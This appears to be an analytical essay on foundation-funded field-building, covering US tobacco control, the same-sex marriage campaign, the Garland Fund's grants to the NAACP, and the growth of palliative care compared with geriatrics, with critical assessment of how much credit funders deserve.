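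Tobacco companies disputed the medical research and promoted supposedly healthier cigarettes. State pre-emption laws, which prevent towns from adopting stricter rules than the state's, threatened the smoke-free campaign more directly. SmokeLess States coalitions blocked pre-emption bills in eight states and persuaded four others to repeal all or part of their pre-emption laws.

The companies could also change prices faster than any legislature could. In April 1993 Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by about 25 percent, and its competitors followed. Chaloupka and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Gruber and Zinman that these cuts caused more than a quarter of the subsequent rise in youth smoking. This rise prompted the foundation to adopt a national strategy.

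Some of the industry's tactics backfired. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress in a televised hearing that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next year, internal documents from a major producer showed that this was false, and the public outrage helped the campaigners.

Negotiating with the industry divided the field. In 1996 a vice president of the Campaign began working with state attorneys general on a settlement and, by many accounts, represented the White House in the talks. Many advocates opposed any deal and criticised the Campaign for taking part. The agreement failed in the Senate, and the weaker settlement of 1998 disappointed much of the movement and produced less money for prevention than campaigners had hoped. Over the next ten years the states received $203.5 billion from tobacco taxes and settlements but spent only $6.5 billion, about 3 percent,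 on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008).

### The foundation's 2011 evaluation

In 2009 the foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess its two decades of tobacco work. The evaluators reviewed grant records and published research, analysed government data, and interviewed more than 50 staff members, grantees and collaborators. They attributed much of the fall in youth smoking to a comprehensive approach that included higher state taxes, more smoke-free places and effective advertising.

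They also commissioned Chaloupka to estimate the effects of three policy changes with SimSmoke, a computer model that uses earlier research on each policy to predict how many people will smoke. The estimates cover smokers of all ages.

| Policy change, 1993 to mid-2009 | Fewer smokers in 2010 |
|---|---|
| State and federal tax increases | 2.4 million |
| Price rise after the 1998 settlement, in addition to the taxes | 1.3 million |
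| State smoke-free laws alone | 1.7 million |
| All three together | 5.3 million |

According to the same model, the three changes had prevented about 60,000 deaths by 2010 and would prevent 2.1 million by 2063. The estimates leave out local laws, advertising and help with quitting, so the evaluators considered them conservative. As an upper limit, they calculated that 11.4 million more adults would have smoked in 2009 if the smoking rate had stayed at its 1990 level.

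In the model, taxes and smoke-free laws together produce slightly fewer non-smokers than the sum of their separate effects, so these figures do not show that the combination achieved more than its parts. The tactics may still have strengthened each other in ways the model leaves out. For example, coalitions helped get taxes passed, and some of those taxes paid for state anti-smoking programmes. The evaluators thought such links were important but could not measure them.

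The evaluators also could not say how much the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had contributed. *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), the foundation's own summary, says that nobody can fairly divide credit for the results among the funders and advocates. The evaluators compared the task to working out how much of a winning football team's score belongs to the coach. They found that state laws increased overall as the foundation's grants continued, but they could not connect particular laws to particular grants.

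The evaluators nevertheless calculated that the foundation had spent $29 for each potential year of life saved. This makes its grants look far more cost-effective than the evidence supports, because the calculation counts only the foundation's spending but includes the results of everyone's work. The American Legacy Foundation was spending $100 million to $200 million a year on advertising. Chaloupka was not a fully independent judge either, since his *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research* (2009) lists grants from the foundation going back to 1993.

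Open Philanthropy's reviewer found that the foundation's evaluations often claimed credit for laws without showing what its grantees had done to pass them. For instance, they report that a Montana coalition contributed to a smoking ordinance in Helena, but not how large its role was or whether the ordinance would have passed anyway. A separate evaluation of the Campaign relied on almost 70 interviews with officials, journalists, researchers and advocates, including some of its critics (Harvard Family Research Project, 2007). Such interviews can show whether people in the field valued the Campaign, but not how much it reduced smoking.

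A better test would have been difficult to design because, according to the National Academies, every state had some federal money for tobacco control by the mid-1990s, leaving no state without such funding for comparison. The evaluators of ASSIST, a federal programme that funded coalitions in 17 states, faced a similar problem because other states adopted its methods. They still concluded that the programme worked (National Cancer Institute, 2020).

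### The effects of prices, the settlement and advertising

The evidence is strongest for prices. Chaloupka and colleagues reviewed well over 100 studies, most of which imply that a 10 percent price increase reduces cigarette consumption by 2.5 to 5 percent. Teenagers usually respond more strongly, because they have less money and have smoked for less time, though some studies have found no difference between age groups. In one study, a 10 percent increase reduced smoking among 15- to 17-year-olds by about 10 percent. Another found that it reduced the chance of starting to smoke daily by 8 to 12 percent, but the chance of trying cigarettes at all by only 1 to 3 percent. Teenagers usually get their first cigarettes from other people and start buying their own later, which would explain the difference.

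Adjusted for inflation, cigarette prices more than doubled between 1990 and 2009. The timing is also consistent with prices affecting youth smoking, which rose after the price cuts of 1993 and fell as prices climbed in the late 1990s. The settlement accounts for part of this effect, because companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack immediately after signing it, on top of an increase of more than 25 cents around the time of earlier settlements with four states.

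The truth campaign probably contributed too, but it cannot have started the decline, because youth smoking had been falling for about three years when the advertisements began. A study in the *American Journal of Public Health* attributed 22 percent of the fall between 2000 and 2002 to the campaign, as Shannon Jenkins reported in the *Henry Herald*. Bridgespan's case study describes truth as a major factor in the fall from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 15.7 percent in 2013, but the 22 percent estimate covers only two years of that period.

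State programmes seem to have had a moderate effect. Between 1998 and 2001, smoking among Florida's 10th graders fell by 29 percent, compared with 23 percent nationally, so about four-fifths of Florida's fall matched the national one. This comparison may understate the effect of comprehensive programmes, because the national figure includes other states that had them. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids drew a stronger conclusion from figures like these, that states with comprehensive programmes were driving much of the national decline. A 2005 study cited by the Campaign estimated that youth smoking would have been 3 to 14 percent lower between 1991 and 2000 if every state had spent the CDC's recommended minimum.

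These estimates cover only part of the decline. High school smoking in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey had halved from its peak, to 18.1 percent, by 2011, according to a 2014 statement from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The evidence on prices, the settlement and the truth campaign mostly concerns the decline up to that point. Later tax increases, vaping, and a drop in the number of teenagers whose friends or parents smoked could all have contributed to the decline since then.

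### What would have happened without the field

Some of the price increases would have happened anyway. Congress raised the federal tax in the 1980s and early 1990s mainly to reduce the deficit, and used the 2009 increase to pay for children's health insurance. But state coalitions campaigned for cigarette taxes, and politicians increasingly argued for them on health grounds, using research the foundation had helped fund. The field therefore probably made the increases larger and more frequent.

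State attorneys general and leaked industry documents did more to bring about the settlement than any plan the field had agreed on. The settlement might well have happened without the Campaign. The truth campaign depended on settlement money, so it was partly a result of the lawsuits too, although it also drew on the field's experience with advertising.

Smoke-free laws are the clearest achievement of organised advocates. They went from city to city asking for restrictions that the industry opposed and that brought governments no revenue. But many of these laws came before the foundation's first tobacco grant, and volunteers and health charities did much of the work. The foundation's money is more likely to have helped spread the laws to whole states.

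The Philanthropy Roundtable doubts that anyone can say what would have happened without the foundation, because smoking had been falling since the 1960s. This is a good reason not to credit the foundation with the whole decline, but a weaker reason not to credit the field, because health charities, researchers and nonsmokers' groups were at work for most of that time. The Philanthropy Roundtable also notes that smoking fell faster and further in the United States than in most other countries. The field probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but there is no reliable estimate of how much the foundation or the Campaign contributed.

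The foundation began winding down its tobacco work in 2003 to concentrate on childhood obesity. Many of the grassroots coalitions faded when its funding ended, and adult smoking stopped falling between 2004 and 2009. The lost funding may have contributed, though Chaloupka and colleagues point to cigarette prices, which held steady for much of that decade. In 2013 the foundation resumed tobacco work through a three-year project with the Campaign (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2013).

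Adult smoking has fallen from 42 percent in the mid-1960s to 9 percent, according to Fortune (2026). But the field has lost some federal support. The Campaign is asking the government to reinstate the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, and it objects to the FDA's decision to authorise several fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. In November 2026 it called on Congress to investigate why the administration had let Geek Bar e-cigarettes into the country. In the 2025 survey, 64 percent of students who vaped had used Geek Bar.

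## The campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States

In 2004 Massachusetts became the first American state to let same-sex couples marry, and voters in 13 other states amended their constitutions to forbid it. Eleven years later the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the country. In the years between, the main gay rights organisations wrote a joint strategy, and a group of foundations paid for much of the work. The strategy survives, so readers can compare what this field planned with what happened. Some gay and lesbian people objected that marriage was the wrong goal for the campaign.

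### The 2005 strategy

By mid-2005, 18 states had banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions. Many of these bans also covered civil unions, which give couples nearly all the legal rights of marriage under another name. That May, ten people from ten organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), met for two days in Jersey City to plan a response. The Gill Foundation, which funds gay rights work, paid for the meeting. The group's paper, *Winning Marriage* (Adams, Bonauto, Broaddus and colleagues, 2005), estimated that same-sex couples could have the right to marry in every state within 15 to 25 years.

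The paper set an intermediate target for the first 15 to 20 years, which it called 10/10/10/20. Ten states would have same-sex marriage, ten would have civil unions, and ten would have weaker protections, such as domestic partnerships or laws against discrimination. In the other 20, campaigners would try to improve attitudes towards gay people and pass local measures. To show that this was realistic, the paper sorted the states into the four groups, with New York and California in the first and Texas and Alabama in the last, but stressed that the lists were not predictions.

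The group wanted to wait until late in the campaign to seek federal action. It argued that Congress and the Supreme Court seldom set new norms and more often make the last few states accept what most have already adopted, as with racial segregation and sex discrimination. An early Supreme Court victory might even backfire by leading Congress to send the states a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage. The group expected to defeat such an amendment, but thought the fight would take five to seven years.

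Under the plan, lawyers would therefore begin in state courts, in states where they were likely to win and where opponents would struggle to reverse the result by amending the state constitution. They would try to lose as few cases as possible, so that later judges would see a consistent trend. Campaigners would also seek victories in state legislatures, to answer the charge that activist judges were forcing same-sex marriage on the public.

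The group thought none of this would last unless public opinion changed. Most existing research was about how to defeat particular ballot measures, and much less was about how to change people's minds about marriage. The paper proposed a national effort to persuade undecided Americans, with tested messages, trained speakers, paid advertising and volunteers in almost every state. It also proposed that the campaign become able to help friendly politicians and hurt hostile ones in elections.

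### Who coordinated the campaign and who paid for it

Farnham and colleagues write that Freedom to Marry, Evan Wolfson's organisation, led the development of the plan. The plan itself gives Wolfson no special role among its ten authors, and it left open who would run the campaign. Existing groups could collaborate, with a separate new body for public education and local organising, or a single independent organisation could do everything. Freedom to Marry later became something close to the second option, and from about 2010 it acted as the national campaign's headquarters. It closed after the Supreme Court's ruling.

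The main pool of foundation money, the Civil Marriage Collaborative, was older than the plan. Eleven funders set it up in 2004 at the Proteus Fund, a nonprofit that manages joint funds for donors. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the Collaborative's members, who eventually numbered 14, invested more than $153 million altogether, of which more than $20 million, or about 13 percent, went through the shared fund. The members gave the rest separately, but they applied what they had learned together to their own grants. The total was less than a quarter of what the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation alone spent on tobacco control.

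The pooled fund could pay for only part of the strategy because its grants went to charities, which cannot support candidates and can do only limited lobbying under American law. Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement* puts the grants at roughly $2 million a year. Most of the money paid for public education, and campaigners had to find other donors for elections and much of their work on ballot measures. The Collaborative closed in 2016, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center.

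### How the plan fared

Through courts and legislatures, campaigners won marriage in more states than the plan's early targets called for, but they lost the statewide votes it aimed to win. The target was two or three more states within four to five years, and by early 2010 campaigners had won four: Connecticut, Iowa, Vermont and New Hampshire. The plan also called for defeating an expected ballot initiative in California and winning at least one statewide vote in 2008. That year voters in California, Arizona and Florida all passed bans. In 2009 Maine's voters overturned a marriage law that their legislature had just passed.

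After these defeats, the campaigners changed their message. They had mostly talked about equal rights and benefits, and *Winning Marriage* had recommended messages about fairness and equality. Research after the California vote suggested that such arguments left many voters thinking gay couples wanted to marry for different reasons from everyone else. New advertisements focused on love and commitment, and often showed parents or grandparents explaining how they came to accept a gay relative's relationship. In November 2012 the campaign won statewide votes in Maine, Maryland and Washington, and defeated a proposed ban in Minnesota.

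The new message may have helped, but these results do not prove it. In Maine, the vote for same-sex marriage grew by only a few percentage points between 2009 and 2012, no more than support rose in national polls.

The plan to keep the issue out of the federal courts soon failed. In 2009 Theodore Olson and David Boies, two prominent lawyers from outside the movement, challenged California's ban in federal court against the advice of the established groups. Their case restored same-sex marriage in California in 2013 but did not decide the question for other states. On the day it decided their case, the Supreme Court also struck down the federal law that denied recognition to same-sex marriages, in *United States v. Windsor*. Lower federal courts then overturned one state ban after another.

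By June 2015 same-sex couples could marry in 37 states, more than half of which allowed it because of federal rulings. Mary Bonauto, who wrote the 2005 plan with nine others, argued for the couples in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage in the remaining states. The Supreme Court acted late, as the plan had predicted. But the plan had also assumed that if 30 or more states passed constitutional bans, campaigners would have to repeal many of them first. About 30 states passed bans, and hardly any were repealed before the courts struck them down.

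The ruling still stands. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples and wanted the Court to overturn *Obergefell*. The Respect for Marriage Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires the federal government and every state to recognise marriages that were legal where they took place, but it does not require states to issue licences. If the Court overturned *Obergefell*, states that have not repealed their bans could stop marrying same-sex couples, who would then have to marry elsewhere.

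### Why public opinion changed

Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 2001, but 57 percent supported it in 2015. Candid, which publishes information about foundations, calls the Civil Marriage Collaborative one of the key funders behind this shift. The campaign took ten years instead of the 15 to 25 its planners expected. Either it did better than they hoped, or other forces were changing the country faster than they realised.

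Public opinion was already shifting before the campaign had a plan. *Winning Marriage* said that attitudes were changing rapidly and that polls and focus groups showed Americans already thought marriage for same-sex couples was inevitable. It described opponents' bans as a last attempt to stop the trend.

National support for same-sex marriage rose by about 20 percentage points between 2001 and 2015, partly because younger people replaced older ones. Americans who turned 18 in that period made up roughly a quarter of all adults by 2015. Even if they were 50 points more favourable than the people who had died, this would explain only about 12 points of the rise. In polls, support also grew within every generation, including the oldest, so many people must have changed their minds.

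Contact with gay people is a plausible reason for the growth in support for same-sex marriage. More gay people were coming out, and Americans who have a gay friend or relative are more likely to support same-sex marriage. Part of this link probably exists because people are more willing to come out to relatives who already seem sympathetic. Direct evidence has been hard to get. In 2014 the journal *Science* published an experiment in which a short conversation with a gay canvasser seemed to change voters' views for months, but it retracted the paper the next year after the lead author failed to produce the original data.

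The effects of contact and campaigning are also difficult to separate. The later advertisements introduced gay couples and their families to people who did not know any, and once a state allowed same-sex marriage, its residents had married gay neighbours.

The wider culture was also changing, both in America and abroad. The Netherlands began allowing same-sex couples to marry in 2001, Canada and Spain followed in 2005, and Irish voters approved same-sex marriage a month before the American ruling. This suggests that the American foundations and their plan were not essential for opinion to shift, though these countries had their own campaigners and so do not show what would have happened without any. Support also grew in the Southern states that the plan had left for last.

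The campaign probably influenced the law more than it influenced opinion. Campaigners chose the couples and courts for lawsuits, defended same-sex marriage in Massachusetts while no other state had it, and persuaded individual legislators. This work helped turn growing public support into marriage laws in particular states, and federal judges could later point to years of experience there. Without it, same-sex marriage would probably have become legal later and in fewer states at first.

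### Movement capture in the NAACP

Money from foundations can also change what a movement asks for. Some critics believe that foundations intend this. *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage* (Bhargava, 2026) summarises their view that foundations use grants to tame people who criticise unjust systems, while the foundations' charitable language makes those systems look legitimate. Megan Ming Francis's theory of movement capture is harder to dismiss because it applies even to a sympathetic funder, if the movement depends on the money.

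Her main example is the NAACP, which took money from the Garland Fund, a foundation about as radical as any America had. Charles Garland, a young heir who disapproved of private property, gave the fund his inheritance of about $1 million in 1922. Its directors were mostly white socialists, labour organisers and civil libertarians. One of the fund's first grants paid for the NAACP's newspaper advertisements against lynching.

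Francis used the archives of both organisations for *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). She classified the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence received more attention than labour, education or voting in every year until 1931. After that, attention to education rose sharply.

She connects this to a change in the Fund's policy. Garland had told the directors not to control their grantees, but in May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects sponsored by board members or their committees. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black director, had advised the Fund in 1924 to put the campaign against lynching first. Help for Black schools came last among his five proposals. In 1929 a committee of the Fund drew up a large programme for the NAACP that set aside $10,000 for work against lynching,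 the smallest item in the budget. The revised programme of 1930 left that item out.

Letters from that spring show how the revision came about. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long over the proposal. White asked him to explain exactly what he wanted and promised to supply it. When White sent a draft, he told Ernst he had "no pride of authorship". The Fund's board voted six to five to approve $100,000.

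The letters are good evidence that the Fund shaped the proposal, but weaker evidence that it chose to focus on schools. The 1930 programme covered lawsuits over education, segregated railway cars, juries and housing. The campaign narrowed to schools largely because the Depression reduced what the Fund could pay, and Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, made the final decision to do so. The minutes show when the NAACP's priorities changed, but not why.

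The legal historian John Fabian Witt has argued that the NAACP captured the Fund, and *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) traces the schools campaign to Black leaders. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, applied to the Fund for money to study unequal schools in the South. Johnson told the Fund in 1924 that better schools would help Black workers gain a place in industry. On this account, the NAACP's leaders described their plans in terms that a board of labour radicals would accept. Several of those radicals distrusted courts and opposed the grant.

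Witt also points out that the Fund eventually paid barely $30,000 for the lawsuits, about 3 percent of its total spending, so they were a minor project for the Fund. But Francis's argument depends on how much the money mattered to the NAACP, which had never been offered so large a grant.

Witt is now less interested in who captured whom. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he describes a "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations learned about organising from the unions, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism hindered them. He and Francis may both be partly right about the grant, since Johnson helped lead the NAACP and also sat on the committee that designed its programme. Francis's best-supported claims are that the Fund declined to pay for the work Johnson had put first, and that the NAACP was too poor to insist.

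### The complaint that marriage displaced other priorities

Staff from gay rights and civil liberties groups wrote the marriage strategy, and no foundation officer was among its authors. By then, couples had already taken the issue to court and opponents had put it on the ballot. But funders still had considerable power over the campaign. The strategy called for consulting the main donors before deciding how to run the campaign, and for launching it only if a study showed that enough money was available. Under one of its two proposals, a group could join the steering committee only by committing serious resources, which would have favoured large organisations.

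An addendum to *Winning Marriage* acknowledges that many gay and lesbian people would have preferred not to make marriage a leading issue, and that some of the people who wrote the plan agreed. Some critics wanted the law to protect couples and families whether or not they married. Others thought that discrimination at work or homelessness among gay teenagers was more urgent.

The paper argued that courts, legislatures and voters were already debating how to treat gay couples in terms of marriage, and that campaigners could influence that debate but not change its subject. It also said that the campaign would change attitudes and build an organisation that would help with other goals, and that equality in jobs, schools and parenting could come at the same time. A second working group was about to start on discrimination laws.

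This turned out to be too optimistic. When the Supreme Court ruled on marriage in 2015, more than half the states still had no law against firing people for being gay. Nationwide protection came only in 2020, through another Supreme Court ruling. The marriage campaign may not have caused the delay, because Congress had been failing to pass such a law for decades before 2005.

Disputes like this are one reason some organisers dislike hearing their movements called fields. They judge a movement partly by whether its members choose its goals. The 2018 Stanford Social Innovation Review article on field catalysts suggests that the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King led, was an early field catalyst. The label covers the group's coordination of other organisations, but not the mass protest that gave it much of its power. One funder whose work Farnham and colleagues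 admired told them that the word "field" was too neutral for what his foundation did.

Funders have accepted some of the criticism. Bhargava, who runs the Freedom Together Foundation, concedes that few large liberal foundations openly try to transform society. Farnham and colleagues advise sharing decisions, which addresses the worry about funders' control, a worry that also arises in AI safety. Wolfson's preference for a critical mass over general agreement is easier to defend for marriage than for the NAACP in 1930. People in the marriage campaign who disagreed could look for other donors and work on other issues, but the NAACP had no other large donor to turn to.

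## Palliative care and geriatrics: two medical specialties backed by foundations

Palliative care relieves pain and other distress in people with serious illnesses, and geriatrics is medical care for old people. American foundations backed both with nearly the same tools: fellowships, academic centres, research grants, new curricula and questions in licensing exams. About four in five American hospitals with at least 50 beds now have a palliative care team. But the country has fewer certified geriatricians than in 2000, although one foundation spent more than twice as much on geriatrics as the two main funders of palliative care spent on that field combined.

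Palliative care grew out of hospice, which is care for people in their last months. In 1982 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover hospice. According to Bridgespan, the National Hospice Organization had led a campaign for this with support from the W.K. Kellogg Foundation. Patients who chose hospice had to give up treatment meant to cure them, and relatively few chose it. Most Americans still died in hospitals, where hardly anyone specialised in caring for the dying.

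### The SUPPORT study

In 1986 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation called a meeting of researchers to discuss how doctors made decisions about dying patients. The researchers came away believing that hospitals often gave intensive treatment to old and fatally ill people even when their families objected. The foundation then paid for SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, which ran at five medical centres until 1994. The study and its publicity cost $31 million, according to *Death Is Certain. Strategy Isn't* (Patrizi, Thompson and Spector, 2008).

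The researchers first observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening conditions. They reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995 that only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. According to relatives, half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

The researchers expected better information to change how doctors acted, and tested this on 4,804 more patients. Doctors treating 2,652 of them received statistical estimates of each patient's risk of death or severe disability. Specially trained nurses also asked these patients and their families what they wanted, and gave the doctors written accounts of the answers. The other patients received the usual care.

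The programme failed. About 40 percent of its patients discussed resuscitation with a doctor, compared with 37 percent of patients outside it. The programme did not reduce pain or time in intensive care.

The foundation had prepared a campaign to publicise a success. Its president, Steven Schroeder, decided to publicise the failure instead, as evidence that the problem was serious and hard to solve, and newspapers across the country put it on their front pages. Kathleen Foley, a neurologist who directed another foundation programme on dying, called the study's publication a tipping point. The study's result also gave funders a practical reason to change their approach, since better information alone had not changed what doctors did.

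### What the foundations paid for

Foley's programme, the Project on Death in America, was already under way. The financier George Soros had set it up in October 1994, partly because of his experience of his parents' deaths, and it had given away $45 million by the end of 2003, according to the Open Society Institute's *Transforming the Culture of Dying*. *Improving Care at the End of Life* (Patrizi, Thompson and Spector, 2011) reports that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation made 337 grants worth nearly $170 million between 1996 and 2005. The two programmes cost about $215 million, not counting the money for SUPPORT.

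One of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's first large grants relied on persuasion. From 1997 the foundation paid the American Medical Association to train doctors who would train other doctors, an approach that could in theory reach every practising physician in the country. The course produced a widely copied curriculum but fell far short of reaching them all. Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, who succeeded Schroeder as president, concluded that persuasion works less well than changing what medical schools teach and what exams test.

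The two foundations' staff came to think that medicine responds mainly to legitimacy, the opinions of other doctors, and money. In 1998 a small grant helped the National Board of Medical Examiners strengthen the questions on dying in its licensing exams. The funders expected that medical schools would then have to teach the subject, so they would need textbooks and qualified teachers, and the teachers would need research grants and clinics to train in. Other grants paid for each of these. Stephen McPhee, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed the best-selling medical textbooks and worked with publishers to improve them. In a 2001 survey, 40 percent of publishers and editors said they had added material.

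Doctors disagreed about whether palliative care should become a specialty. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation did not want to divide medicine further and took no position, but it paid for training standards and a better certification exam. The Project on Death in America funded efforts to win recognition for the specialty. The American Board of Medical Specialties approved hospice and palliative medicine as a subspecialty in 2006, and by 2010 there were 74 fellowship programmes with 181 places.

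Patrizi and colleagues consider a $943,480 grant to the Department of Veterans Affairs the most successful attempt to change a whole system of care. Because the department runs its own hospitals, it could order the change, and by 2003 it required all its units to offer palliative care.

Some of the foundation's work on pain may have done harm. June Dahl, a pharmacologist with a foundation grant, worked with the body that accredits American hospitals to add pain assessment to its standards. Critics later blamed the standards for encouraging doctors to prescribe too many opioids, though it is unclear how much the standards contributed to the addiction crisis.

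Patrizi and colleagues conclude that the foundation played a major part in building the field. The foundation commissioned their study, which relies mostly on interviews and grant files. Of the 63 people they interviewed from outside the foundation, 31 had received its grants.

### How many hospitals have a palliative care team

Farnham and colleagues report that the share of hospitals with a palliative care team, among those with at least 50 beds, rose from 7 percent in 2001 to 72 percent in 2019. Both figures come from *America’s Care of Serious Illness* (Morrison, Meier and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Center to Advance Palliative Care and a partner organisation.

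The first figure is probably much too low. *Palliative care leadership centers are key to the diffusion of palliative care* (*Health Affairs*, 2018) puts the share at 25 percent in 2000. Patrizi and colleagues count 632 hospitals with palliative care that year, which would be about a quarter of the 2,409 hospitals in the 2019 report. According to the Center's own chart, *Palliative Care Programs in U.S. Hospitals with 50 or more beds, 2000-2020*, the share "more than tripled" to over 83 percent, so it must have started below 28 percent. The share therefore roughly tripled between 2000 and 2019, a large change but far less than the tenfold rise that Farnham and colleagues describe.

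*Palliative Care In U.S. Hospitals* (2026), from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, puts the latest share of hospitals with a palliative care programme at 80.1 percent, based on hospitals' own answers to a 2024 survey. Hospitals with a programme are mostly large and handle 89.3 percent of the country's admissions.

The number of hospitals with a palliative care team seems to have stopped growing. The state figures in the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *Hospital Palliative Care Prevalence, 2024 vs. 2019* (2024) add up to 1,723 such hospitals in the 2019 edition and 1,659 in the 2024 edition. The share of hospitals with a team still rose, from 72 to 84 percent, because the total number of hospitals fell from 2,409 to 1,985. In Alabama, 22 of 56 hospitals had a team in the 2019 edition, compared with 18 of 28 in the 2024 edition. That many hospitals are unlikely to have closed in five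 years, so the fall in the total probably has more to do with which hospitals the survey covered.

### Which organisation deserves the credit

Farnham and colleagues credit the National Hospice and Palliative Care Organization, the successor to the National Hospice Organization, with helping to increase the number of hospital teams. It holds conferences where people who provide this care share what they know. But the Center to Advance Palliative Care, whose report Farnham and colleagues cite for the figures, deserves more credit because its main job was helping hospitals start these teams.

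Diane Meier, who ran a palliative care programme at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, set up the Center in 1999 with a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. She concluded that neither patients nor their doctors wanted a "good death", and that trying to make every doctor good at palliative care was probably futile. So she stopped talking about dying and instead offered doctors a team that could advise on pain and spend time with distressed families. She also developed a financial case for hospital managers. When a public television series on dying featured the Center, more than 1,200 hospitals contacted it.

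The Center could not help them all itself, so in 2003 it chose six established programmes around the country to train the others. By 2018, more than 1,240 hospital teams had trained at these sites, and 80 percent of them started a service within two years, according to *Palliative care leadership centers are key to the diffusion of palliative care*.

The training may not have caused all those services to open, because hospitals that send staff on such a course have usually already decided that they want a team. Meier is also one of the article's authors, so it is not an independent assessment. About a quarter of hospitals already had a team by 2000, when the Center had barely begun, so the Center probably sped up growth that was already under way. The National Hospice and Palliative Care Organization has a better claim to credit for the growth of hospice, from 3,300 programmes in 2003 to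 about 5,000 in 2009.

### Whether patients are better off

The Center to Advance Palliative Care's *State-by-State Report Card* (2019) graded states only on how many hospitals had palliative care teams. A hospital can have a team that few of its patients see, and the report card did not examine how many patients the teams reached or how good their care was.

The best evidence that palliative care helps patients comes from randomised trials that offered it early, alongside cancer treatment. Marie Bakitas, Jennifer Temel and Camilla Zimmermann led the best known of these.

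| Trial | Patients | Effect on quality of life and other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bakitas, 2009 | 322 with advanced cancer, mostly in rural New England | 4.6 points better on a 184-point scale |
| Temel, 2010 | 151 with newly diagnosed metastatic lung cancer | 6.5 points better on a 136-point scale after 12 weeks; 16 percent had symptoms of depression, compared with 38 percent; median survival of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 |
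| Zimmermann, 2014 | 461 with advanced cancer at 24 clinics in Toronto | No significant difference after three months; 6.4 points better on a 156-point scale after four |
| Temel, 2017 | 350 with newly diagnosed incurable lung or digestive cancers | No significant difference after 12 weeks; about 5 points better on a 108-point scale after 24 |

Temel's 2010 trial attracted the most attention because patients who received palliative care lived longer, but it was small and took place at one hospital. In 2016 Dio Kavalieratos and colleagues reviewed 43 trials with 12,731 patients and found no overall effect on survival. Quality of life improved moderately, by 0.46 standard deviations, within one to three months. In the five trials least prone to bias, it improved by only 0.20.

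Early palliative care therefore seems to modestly improve patients' lives. It is less clear that the typical hospital team does as much good, because patients in the trials usually saw or spoke to a specialist regularly for months, while a hospital team may meet a patient once or twice during a crisis.

National trends are discouraging too. Adam Singer and colleagues, including Joanne Lynn, who had co-directed SUPPORT, used interviews with relatives to study 7,204 people who died between 1998 and 2010. The share who had been in pain in their last year rose from 54 to 61 percent, and depression also became more common. The spread of hospital teams had not yet visibly improved how Americans died, although these symptoms might have increased even more without palliative care because people were living longer with chronic illnesses.

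Access is also unequal, although the usual figures exaggerate part of the gap. Farnham and colleagues report that in 2013 only 7 percent of palliative and hospice patients were Hispanic and 8 percent were Black, compared with 17 and 12 percent of the population. But most of these patients are old, and the Hispanic population is young. Hispanic people accounted for only about 6 percent of deaths that year, so by this measure they were not underrepresented, whereas Black people accounted for nearly 12 percent of deaths and were. Neither comparison shows whether the care was equally good.

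### The Hartford Foundation and the shortage of geriatricians

By the early 1980s geriatrics had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was small for a country whose population was about to age. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to build the specialty. By 2012 it had made 560 geriatrics grants worth $451 million, according to Muehlhauser (2017), who studied the early growth of several fields for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The money went to academic centres, research, curricula, and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. The foundation's grantees also got questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, as the funders of palliative care did for their field.

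The number of certified geriatricians fell anyway, from 10,270 in 2000 to 7,413 in 2022, as the geriatrician Jerry Gurwitz pointed out in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. The population aged 65 and over grew by about 65 percent in that time, so the number of older Americans per geriatrician rose from 3,400 to 7,800.

Part of the fall reflects a change in the rules. Until 1994 doctors could become certified geriatricians through experience, without a fellowship, and many of them later let their certificates lapse. Palliative care had a similar arrangement until 2012, so its numbers may also fall for the same reason. But geriatrics also has trouble attracting young doctors. In recent years its fellowship programmes have often filled only about half their places, while those in palliative care have filled most of theirs.

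Muehlhauser has little doubt that geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the Hartford Foundation, though he stresses that his case study was quick and based on few sources. The fall in numbers is consistent with his view, since there might have been even fewer geriatricians without the grants. The foundation also trained many people outside the specialty, including the nurses and social workers who look after most old patients. But it did not produce enough specialists for an ageing country, if that was its aim.

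### Why palliative care spread and geriatrics did not

Low pay is the usual explanation for the shortage of geriatricians. A 2008 Institute of Medicine report put their average earnings in 2005 at $163,000, compared with $175,000 for general internists, who had less training. Nearly all geriatricians' patients are on Medicare, which generally pays doctors less than private insurers do.

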